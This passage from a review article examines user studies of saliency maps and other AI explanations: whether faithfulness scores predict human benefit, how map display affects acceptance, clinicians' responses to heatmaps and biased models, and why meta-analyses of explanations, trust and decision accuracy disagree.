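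Grad-CAM's advantage was small, at two or three percentage points, and may not be due to the method's calculations, because the experiment also displayed each method's maps in a different style. Grad-CAM's maps appeared as smooth colours over the photograph, LIME's as cut-out sections, and guided backpropagation's as outlines.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) kept the attribution method constant and varied the network. They showed 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision plain gradient maps from three networks: an ordinary one, one with adversarial training (which teaches a network to resist images altered to fool it), and one with adversarial training that also smoothed its internal feature maps. Each student rated 60 maps, without knowing which network they came from, on statements including "Based on this explanation,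 I trust the model's classification."

| Network | Trust (1 to 5) | Accuracy on clothing images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial training | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students put more trust in the classifications of the two networks that were about ten points less accurate on ordinary images. These networks had the better-looking maps, whereas in the early experiments with crowd workers, the more accurate model did.

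The higher ratings have some justification, because the two networks with adversarial training resisted attacks much better. On CIFAR-10, they classified about 54% of attacked images correctly, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary network. But the students could not see that from a map, and their comments were about appearance. They described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object. The maps' faithfulness changed much less than the ratings. On the ROAD test of faithfulness, where higher is better, the three networks scored 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 for clothing and 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 for CIFAR-10. The one-point rise in trust is therefore mostly evidence that the maps looked plausible.

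### Whether automatic scores predict a benefit to people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, but automatic scores may not be a reliable substitute. Kares and colleagues computed seven such scores for the maps in their experiment. Guided backpropagation did best on four of them, including deletion and the energy-based pointing game, yet people learned more from Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation had also failed Adebayo and colleagues' weight test.

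Colin and colleagues compared each method's deletion score with how much it improved people's predictions. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. For the wolves and the leaves, some of the least helpful methods were among the best on deletion. The negative trend may be due to chance, because there were only six methods for each collection. But the data don't support the idea that a method with a better deletion score will help people more.

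Scores based on the object's outline did little better in Nguyen and colleagues' study. For each of 150 correctly labelled photographs, they compared three such scores with the share of people who had judged the label correctly. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a score that counts a map as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5. For Extremal Perturbation on ImageNet, and for both methods on dog breeds, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

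These correlations probably understate the true relationship, because noise in the measurements pushes them towards zero. Each group had at least 30 people who answered 30 questions each, spread over 450 images, so the figure for a single photograph often rests on about two answers. With two answers, a photograph whose true difficulty is 70% can only be measured as 0%, 50% or 100%. Even allowing for this noise, the scores would be of little use for choosing maps one at a time.

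Kares and colleagues also checked, within each method, whether people estimated the network's accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. Of the 21 comparisons (seven scores for each of three methods), twelve were significant, but in seven of those a better score went with worse estimates. For example, when LIME's maps did better on insertion, people's estimates were less accurate. Deletion and the energy-based pointing game were the most promising scores. Better results on each went with better estimates for two of the three methods, and neither had a significant relationship in the wrong direction.

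Even these results are fragile, because each comparison rests on only 12 classes and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between classes. A single class with unusual maps could make a result significant on its own if the network's accuracy on that class happened to be easy to guess.

Part of the mismatch is expected, because a deletion score measures how well a map reflects the model, but people can benefit only from what they can read off the map. Colin and colleagues tested whether complicated maps were harder to use, measuring complexity by the size of the compressed image file. Simpler maps were more useful for the wolves, but the results for the leaves were inconclusive. Faithfulness still matters, but a developer who has picked a method by its deletion score still doesn't know whether it will help users.

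### Whether people notice a map that does not explain the model

Two of these experiments included maps that contained no information about the model. In Colin and colleagues' study, these maps lowered the share of correct predictions by 3 points on the wolves and 4 on the foxes, and raised it by less than 2 on the leaves. These differences are too small and inconsistent to establish the researchers' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The comparison does show that Grad-CAM's gain of 21 points on the wolves did not come merely from having a coloured map to look at.

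In Nguyen and colleagues' study, by contrast, people did about as well with the unrelated heatmap as with Grad-CAM. They also rejected labels more often, which raised their score on the classifier's mistakes. One difference between the experiments is what people needed from the map. To predict that a network will call a husky in snow a wolf, people must find out that the network uses the snow, and only a map of the network can show them that. Deciding whether a bird is a lorikeet requires looking at the bird, so any heatmap that marks the bird is enough.

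Alqaraawi and colleagues cite a similar result for text. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake reviews, highlighting words raised people's trust in a model's predictions even when the highlighting was random.

People can tell when a map misses the object, but noticing that it misrepresents the model is a different skill. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) studied Grad-CAM maps of blurred photographs. When an ordinary network labelled a blurred picture of a man with a fish as "fish", the map marked the man. The researchers accept that such a map shows what was important to the network in the blurred image, but they call it unfaithful because by "faithful" they mean similar to the map for the sharp photograph. They trained a new network whose maps of blurred images stay close to the maps for the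 sharp versions.

In the first experiment, 32 people rated from 1 to 10 how well different maps represented the label. For blurred photographs, the map made from the sharp original averaged 7.8. The new network's maps averaged between 6.0 and 7.2, depending on the blur, and the ordinary network's between 3.1 and 5.0. People explained their low ratings by saying that a map marked the wrong object, was too wide or too narrow, or had the wrong shape. All of these are comparisons with the object, so the ratings measured plausibility.

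A second experiment, with 155 people, showed that maps of this kind can still be useful. Participants had to work out what was in a blurred photograph, given the network's label and a map. With weak blur, they chose the wrong label 18.2% of the time with the ordinary network's maps and 9.5% with the new network's. With strong blur, neither kind of map improved their choices, although people still rated the new network's maps as more helpful. The new network's maps helped with weak blur by showing people where to look for the fish. A map that correctly revealed the network's reliance on the man would have helped less with this task, though it would have been more useful to someone checking the network.

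### How the display changes the judgement

How software displays a saliency map's scores can affect whether people accept the map. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Grad-CAM maps that fitted an object imperfectly. They divided 90 people into three groups, who saw the maps as heatmaps, as contour lines, or as masks that showed or hid each part of the image. Each person worked through 60 maps. For each map, they saw nine versions side by side, with different cut-offs for which scores were displayed, and selected the versions that captured the object well.

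People tolerated maps that spilled over the edge of the object more than maps that covered too little of it. On average, they accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when a map was too large and 2.4 when it was too small. This preference favours the broad blobs of Grad-CAM over a method that marks only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the edges of an enlarged heart, even if the narrower map is more faithful.

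The format mattered most for the oversized maps. People accepted an average of 3.9 versions as heatmaps and 4.2 as contours, but only 2.6 as masks. In a heatmap, they could see that the area around the object had lower scores, and discount it, while a mask gave every visible part the same weight. As a map's overlap with the object grew, acceptance rose faster for heatmaps and contours than for masks. Maps whose scores were concentrated in a few clear areas did better than maps with more varied scores.

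People preferred a high cut-off, which shrinks the visible area, for oversized maps and a low one, which enlarges it, for undersized maps. A designer can therefore make either kind of map more convincing by adjusting the cut-off until the patch fits the object, without changing any scores. Two maps of the same photograph may look different only because their software used different cut-offs. Zhao and colleagues used one colour scale throughout, from dark for low scores to bright for high ones, so their experiment does not show whether the usual red and blue would make people more or less willing to accept a map.

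## What experiments with doctors found

Medicine is a hard test for saliency maps. Doctors already read scans well on their own, so a map has to show them something useful that they would otherwise miss, and each mistake can mean a missed cancer or needless surgery. Doctors can also check the marked region against their own reading of the scan, which a layperson judging dog breeds cannot do, so if maps help anyone catch a model's mistakes, they should help doctors.

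Whether this check works depends on why the model is wrong. Suppose a model wrongly reports pneumonia. If the map marks the collarbone, the doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. If it marks a hazy patch of lung that the model has misread, the map looks reasonable and may reassure her. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes this risk for skin cancer. A dermatologist who finds a relevant feature in the marked area will assume that the model used it, although the map shows only which area influenced the model's output, not why.

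A benefit can therefore disappear in the average. Suppose a model makes 24 mistakes, and its maps mark an odd place in 8 of them and a sensible place in the other 16. Without maps, a doctor catches half of each group, or 12 in all. With maps, she catches 7 of the 8 but only 5 of the 16, again 12 in all.

### A model with a built-in bias

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the case in which a saliency map should help most in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses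 divided by the number of assessments, according to The Hospitalist.

Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to see explanations as well. The explanations were heatmaps of the X-ray, according to the University of Michigan's account by Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density.

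Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table adds the reported changes to that baseline.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The 9.1-point fall is mostly the effect of the biased model's bad predictions, although people often quote it as the effect of the explanations. It compares clinicians who had the biased model and its heatmaps with clinicians who had no AI. The effect of adding heatmaps to the biased model is the difference between the two figures in the bottom row. Jabbour and colleagues report this as an improvement of 2.3 points (the table shows 2.2 because of rounding), which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

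The heatmaps may still have helped. At the upper end of the interval, they would have undone more than half of the damage, but the best estimate is about a fifth. The conditions also favoured the maps, because the biased models relied on things that a clinician could recognise as irrelevant. Even so, to benefit, a clinician had to notice that the map marked bone, work out that bone density can reveal age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut for diagnosing pneumonia. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. Laypeople had the same difficulty with the maps of foxes in Colin and colleagues' experiment.

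### Marking the right place on an X-ray

A mark on the image can make doctors more likely to accept correct advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 223 physicians in the US and Canada reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a written diagnosis. Half of the X-rays also had arrows, drawn by a radiologist, pointing at the area that determined the diagnosis. The advice was always correct. Some participants believed that it came from an AI system, and others that it came from a human radiologist.

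The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among physicians in internal or emergency medicine (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.12). The non-radiologists got 86.8% right when they saw arrows and the advice was labelled as AI, close to the 88.0% that radiologists reached when they saw no arrows and the advice was labelled as human. Years of professional experience, which ranged from six months to 45 years, had no significant effect on accuracy.

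Only one of the two results was statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence of a difference between the specialties than it seems. The gap between 5.7 and 3.4 points is small, and the main analysis did not test whether the arrows helped one group more than the other. The radiologists also had less room to improve, and on the hardest X-ray the arrows appeared to help them substantially too.

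Because all the advice in this experiment was correct, an answer was accurate only if it agreed with the advice, and a doctor who accepted everything would have scored 100%. Gaube and colleagues chose this design to study an ideal case, and they note that physicians in their earlier experiment often failed to reject wrong advice on the same X-rays.

In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians (132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine) each read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two. Some physicians got a local explanation, a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others got a global one, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation.

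| | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either explanation, and the 2.5-point difference between them may be due to chance. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes are better or worse than no explanation.

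The researchers also measured "simple trust", the speed with which physicians moved towards the advice or away from it. It was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong. Simple trust measures reliance, not attitude. Because it divides agreement by time, it rises when doctors decide faster, even if they agree no more often. When the advice was wrong, doctors decided about four seconds faster with boxes but their diagnoses barely changed, so most of the increase probably came from speed. Accepting wrong advice quickly is still worrying, since it leaves less time to notice the mistake.

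The physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two explanations, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect on their behaviour. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that the form of an explanation changes clinicians' behaviour largely without their awareness.

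Laypeople judging ImageNet photographs or mushrooms had done better with similar images than with maps. Doctors showed the opposite pattern when the advice was right, probably because they already know what pneumonia looks like and mainly need to know where to look. The boxes were also tidier than most saliency maps, because radiologists had drawn them around the findings they were meant to explain. An algorithm's map of the same X-ray might cover half a lung or mark a tube.

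### Dermatologists who trusted the model more

Chanda and colleagues built their explanations into the model. Their network detects features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if at least two are present. The display names each feature in words and outlines it on the image. The researchers also trained the network to produce Grad-CAM maps that matched regions drawn by dermatologists, which is partly why the maps were plausible.

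In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles in three phases, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with its confidence level and explanations as well. The explanations combined text with marked regions of the image. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 66.2% alone to 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the confidence level and explanations added. The second increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). The experiment did not test saliency maps alone, because the effects of the marked regions cannot be separated from those of the text.

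Chanda and colleagues report that trust in the system rose by an average of 17.5% and clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, both significant increases over the phase that showed only the model's diagnosis. These percentages make the changes look larger than they were. Judging by the average scores in the same paper, trust rose from about 6.7 to 7.0 on a scale from 1 to 10, and confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8. The percentages seem to average the relative change for each image, which counts a rise from 2 to 4 as +100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only −50%. The fixed order of the phases may also have contributed to the increases, since clinicians could have become more confident with practice.

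Trust depended much more on whether the model agreed with the clinician, averaging 7.6 when they agreed and 4.8 when they did not. When both diagnosed melanoma, trust was also somewhat higher if the model named the same features the clinician had chosen earlier (a correlation of 0.23). Doctors have some reason to trust a model that shares their reasoning, but they will also trust it when both make the same mistake.

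The explanations did not help the clinicians reject wrong diagnoses. Agreement with the model's mistakes rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. The 4.8-point increase was not statistically significant (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9), but any protective effect was probably small, since the lower end of the interval is a reduction of only about one point.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer version of the system in an eye-tracking experiment with 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the outlined regions and text (p = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. But each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images with the plain model and then the same 16 with explanations, so seeing the images a second time may account for some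 of the 2.8-point gain.

### Trials with computed heatmaps

Experiments with drawn arrows and trained outlines do not show how doctors respond to an ordinary saliency map. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested Grad-CAM heatmaps on 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and in some hospitals also report on them. The participants judged whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed an abnormality, first without help, then after seeing a heatmap, and finally after seeing the model's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The model had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in this study. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

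| Examinations | No AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 49.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| Model wrong | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Abnormality present | 62.7 | 58.5 | 70.3 |
| No abnormality | 47.8 | 48.6 | 53.4 |

The heatmaps did not improve accuracy when the model was right, and accuracy fell slightly when it was wrong. This drop was statistically significant on examinations with an abnormality (p = 0.015). Participants who had correctly seen a fracture may have begun to doubt it when the heatmap marked another spot. The model's diagnosis, however, helped considerably when it was right.

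The participants' trust fell during the experiment, from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers, on a scale from 0 to 5. This was sensible, since the model was wrong so often, but its wrong diagnoses still did harm, especially among students. Their accuracy on the examinations it misdiagnosed fell from 59.0% without AI to 49.4% at the end.

Participants read the X-rays in poor conditions, with two-fifths using a mobile phone. Their overall accuracy without AI was only 52% on a yes-or-no question. Each correct answer applied to a whole examination, but participants judged the heatmaps one image at a time, and a fracture may not be visible from every angle. The results are therefore a poor guide to how radiographers perform at work, though the comparison of participants' answers before and after seeing the heatmap used the same images.

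Neurosurgeons read brain scans more accurately with a model's prediction, but adding a saliency map helped little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The 0.8-point gain from the map was not significant and amounts to one more correctly read scan for every five surgeons.

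### Expertise

Experienced doctors are harder to mislead, but wrong AI advice still makes them less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists judged 19.8% of the mammograms correctly when the rating was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%.

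False alarms on scans of the brain's arteries had a similar effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without an AI system that marked suspicious places. On the scans where the system marked something harmless, inexperienced readers gave a completely clear result in 19 of 30 readings without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The marks showed which vessel to check, but the inexperienced readers could not tell a harmless variant from an aneurysm. The experiment compared AI with no AI, so it does not separate the effect of showing a location from the effect of raising an alarm.

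It is less clear who benefits from explanations. Gaube and colleagues found a significant gain only among physicians without training in radiology. In Chanda and colleagues' 2024 experiment, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification) tended to gain more from the explanations, though the correlation was weak (0.2). Clinicians who rarely did dermoscopy had the largest drop in accuracy.

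The two results are compatible because the explanations required different knowledge. An arrow on an X-ray shows an emergency physician where to look, which a radiologist can often work out from the written diagnosis. A phrase such as "polymorphous vessels" is useful only to someone who knows what such vessels look like and can check whether they are there. Doctors with more expertise may therefore have less need for a map to show them where to look, but be better able to use it as evidence they can check.

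### Catching the model's mistakes

Four of these experiments measured how often clinicians were correct when the model was wrong or biased, and compared either different explanations or having an explanation with having none. The table's figures for dermatologists' correct answers are calculated from how often they agreed with wrong diagnoses. There were only two possible diagnoses, so a dermatologist who disagreed with a wrong one was correct.

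| Experiment | Comparison | Correct before or without | Correct with the map or mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Biased predictions, without and with heatmaps | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Chanda and colleagues (2024) | Wrong diagnoses, without and with outlined regions and text | 37.0% | 32.1% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Examinations the model got wrong, before and after the heatmap | 62.3% | 58.8% |
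| 220 physicians reading chest X-rays | Wrong advice, with a typical X-ray and with a box | 26.1% | 23.6% |

None of the four experiments found a significant improvement, and in three the measured result was worse with explanations. The percentages in different rows are not comparable, because the tasks and the kinds of error differed. Only Jabbour and colleagues and Rainey and colleagues tested heatmaps without an added verbal explanation. The experiments also had limited power to detect changes in how people respond to errors, so they could have missed a modest benefit or a modest harm. In the chest X-ray experiment, for example, each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice.

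The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust. Lower trust helps patients only if the doctor then overrules the advice. Rainey and colleagues' participants came to trust the model less, but their accuracy still fell on the examinations it got wrong. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed drug doses. How useful they said the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions.

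Whether an explanation helps doctors find a mistake also depends on the type of mistake. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. In interviews, they said one kind of explanation let them check individual lesions and find local errors. It did not show how the system had combined the lesions into a stage, so they could not check that step.

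Timing may also matter. Kraft and colleagues asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings. When the specialists used AI to review their completed work, explanations improved their detection of individual events by about 30% over AI without explanations, though the review took longer. This is one of the more encouraging results for clinicians, but the explanations covered signals such as brain waves, not images, and included confidence scores as well as importance scores. With only eight participants, the size of the gain is very uncertain.

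Doctors can rely too much on other kinds of supporting evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment in which 46 physicians saw a language model's answers to dermatology questions, with cited sources. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The citations were not randomly assigned, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may have been more believable to begin with. Citations are easier to check than heatmaps because physicians can read what they say, yet these physicians still abandoned most of their correct answers when a citation seemed to support the model's wrong one.

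## Why reviews of the evidence reach different answers

Several reviews since 2022 have pooled experiments like these, and they seem to contradict each other. One finds that explanations are associated with higher trust, two find that explanations have almost no effect on decisions, and another finds a mix of benefits, harms and no effect across the studies it covers. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each review counted.

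### Sixty-eight studies of saliency maps

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, reported in 52 publications. The review covers what people did with the maps, such as how many images they judged correctly. It excludes questionnaires about trust and marks drawn by hand, such as the arrows and boxes that radiologists drew on chest X-rays.

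In 47 of the studies, people also worked without a map or other explanation. Of these, 26 found that maps helped, 14 that they hurt and 33 that they had no effect. The counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit on one measure and none on another. The counts don't show how large the effects were. Only 36 of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis, so some of the benefits and harms may be due to chance.

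The results depended heavily on the task. Maps helped mostly on the model's errors when people judged the model, for example by predicting its output, but mostly when the model was right if people judged the image, for example by deciding whether a scan showed a disease. This makes sense because someone who studies a model already expects it to recognise an obvious dog, so a map adds little until the model fails. Someone who reads a scan benefits from a correctly placed mark but may be misled by a misplaced one. In an experiment by Sayres and colleagues that Müller cites, maps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in normal images.

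Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a model's biases. Maps used as feedback during training also helped people learn to tell similar species apart. Müller found no convincing evidence that maps helped with ordinary image classification, whether the images were easy or hard.

Müller concludes that the choice of attribution method had surprisingly little impact, even though 18 of the 38 studies with more than one version of saliency maps found a difference between versions and only nine found none. The differences were clearest in experiments where people had to name an object after seeing only the fragments of the image that a method had marked, but nobody uses saliency maps that way at work. In other tasks the method mattered less often, with some exceptions. In one experiment, people could tell that a model relied on an artefact when they saw Grad-CAM maps, but did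 no better than chance with Integrated Gradients.

Another 25 studies compared plain saliency maps with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, and the plain maps did worse in 19 of them. Müller warns that researchers often design such studies to show off a new method, so the comparison may not be neutral.

### Trust and decisions across all kinds of explanation

The other reviews cover explanations in general. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies. Of those that compared explanations with no explanation or a random one, about half found a positive effect on trust.

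The survey lists nine papers in which explanations had a positive effect on trust and nine in which the effect was mixed or absent. Only one paper in the second group reports a clear drop in trust. One paper appears in both groups because confidence scores raised trust and Shapley values did not. A medical study counts as mixed because people followed the system more often but did not report significantly more trust in it.

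Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). At that average, differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared is 0.038). Judging by the published variance between studies, the true correlation probably ranges from about 0 in some studies to 0.4 in others.

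This result is weaker evidence about explanations than it sounds, because people who find a system easy to understand may also trust it more whether or not anyone gave them an explanation. Atf and Lewis report no separate figure for experiments that added or removed an explanation. They say they excluded qualitative studies without statistics, yet they describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust through methods such as interviews and observation. They also do not report how many studies used images. Twenty used visual techniques such as Integrated Gradients, but not necessarily on photographs.

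Two meta-analyses deal with decisions instead of trust. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled nine articles, and Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, pooled 14. Both express the effects as standardized mean differences,

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s},$$

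where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average scores of two groups and $s$ is the standard deviation of individual scores. In one of the experiments, people judged from photographs whether meals were high in fat. They got 74% right with the AI's answers and explanations and 68% with the answers alone. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so $d$ is 0.5.

| People with AI and explanations compared with | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
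|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) |
| People with the same AI but no explanations | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |

The effects in the bottom row amount to about one percentage point on the scale of the meal experiment. The two analyses share some experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Neither analysis provides much evidence about saliency maps. Only two of the nine articles in Schemmer and colleagues' analysis used images. The meal experiment used rules and examples as explanations, and the other, on dog breeds, gave only the AI's confidence as an "explanation". Haag's reference list includes a few image experiments, among them Alqaraawi and colleagues' study and two of the mushroom experiments, but the analysis has no separate estimate for images.

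Effects can also be large in both directions even when their average is close to zero. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74 for adding explanations to AI, which means the true effect in a new study is likely to fall within that range. One team could therefore correctly find a clear benefit in its experiment while another correctly finds a clear harm.

### Where the disagreement comes from

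Reviews disagree partly because studies define and measure trust differently. In the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, which used loan decisions, the average trust rating rose from 2.98 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones. Other researchers count agreement with the model as trust, and Rong and colleagues point out that ratings and agreement are often only weakly correlated. The review *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024) identified 30 qualities measured in 73 papers on text and tabular data. Only 19 of the papers used an evaluation framework that another paper in the sample also used. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, also found a lack of validated and standardized measures in 65 user studies.

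The choice of comparison can turn a large effect into almost nothing, as the two rows of the table show. Schemmer and colleagues report in one abstract that explainable AI has a positive effect and that the explanations have no effect, so quoting only the first result gives the wrong impression. Some studies of saliency maps use an even weaker comparison. Müller notes that the few apparent successes in image classification came from experiments that compared either people who saw maps with random guessing or the marked regions with random regions.

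Tasks also differ in whether people can check the answer. Explainable AI improved people's decisions about text by 0.72 standard deviations compared with having no AI, but improved their decisions about tabular data by only 0.01. A person can reread a hotel review that the AI calls fake but can't check whether a defendant will reoffend. However, these gains include the benefit of seeing the AI's answers, so the gap may reflect the quality of those answers more than the explanations.

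A model's accuracy can matter more than any explanation. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) compared decisions people made without AI, with AI predictions, and with both predictions and explanations. The AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of how accurate people's decisions were. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but explanations did not significantly change this tendency.

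Many experiments are also too small. A study would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, but most of the experiments in the two previous sections had fewer than 500 people in total. Much of the apparent benefit may also come from flawed studies. When Haag sorted the comparisons between AI with and without explanations by their risk of bias, the effect was 0.38 in high-risk studies, −0.02 in those with some concerns and 0.07 in low-risk ones. Only the effect in high-risk studies was statistically significant.

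A further problem is that few user studies of saliency maps establish whether the maps are faithful. If a map does not help, it may have contained no correct information, or people may have been unable to use the information it contained. Müller reports that distorted or badly placed maps usually did no more harm than good ones. This finding leaves the effect of faithfulness largely open, because many of the studies varied plausibility instead. Their "low-quality" maps marked areas that people considered irrelevant, and researchers often produced them by training a model to depend on the background, in which case the maps may have been perfectly faithful.

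### One pattern, several findings

A single true pattern can produce most of these results. Suppose that saliency maps make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept a model's answer, whether it is right or wrong. If the model is right with probability $p$ and there are only two possible answers, the share of correct decisions changes by

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1) \text{ points.}$$

| Share of images the model gets right | Change in agreement with the model | Change in correct decisions |
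|---|---|---|
| 90% | +10 points | +8 points |
| 50% | +10 points | 0 |
| One third | +10 points | −3.3 points |

People respond to the maps in the same way in each row. A researcher who counts agreement will report that trust rose in all three, while one who counts correct decisions will report a benefit, no effect or harm, depending on how many of the model's mistakes are in the test. Experimenters often include more mistakes than the model normally makes, to see whether people catch them. The model's answers were wrong half the time in some of Colin and colleagues' tests, and two-thirds of the time in Nguyen and colleagues' main comparison.

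Chance can make the results differ further, even when all the studies measure the same thing. Suppose that explanations truly raise trust ratings by 0.4 standard deviations, which is equivalent to Atf and Lewis's correlation in an experiment with two equal groups. With 20 people in each group, fewer than a quarter of experiments would show a statistically significant rise, so someone counting the papers would find that most "could not confirm" the effect, even though it was present in all of them. With 100 people in each group, about 80% would show a significant rise.

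### Why an explanation changes what people do

Three theories try to explain why people so often accept a wrong answer that comes with an explanation. One simple inequality connects them. Checking an answer is worth the effort if

$$c < q \, s \, g,$$

where $c$ is the cost of checking, $q$ is how likely the person thinks it is that the model is wrong, $s$ is the chance that checking would expose the error, and $g$ is what correcting it would be worth. Suppose a wrong label costs the picture archivist ten minutes later on. If she thinks that a fifth of the labels are wrong and that a check would expose half of the errors, she should spend up to 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 minute on each check.

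Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people take explanations as a general sign that the system is competent and seldom study each one. In the inequality, the explanation lowers $q$. If the archivist sees a neat red patch and concludes that only one label in 20 is wrong, a check is worth just 15 seconds. Some evidence from outside image classification supports this theory. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which over 1,500 people accepted the AI's answers more often when they saw explanations, even when the answers were wrong.

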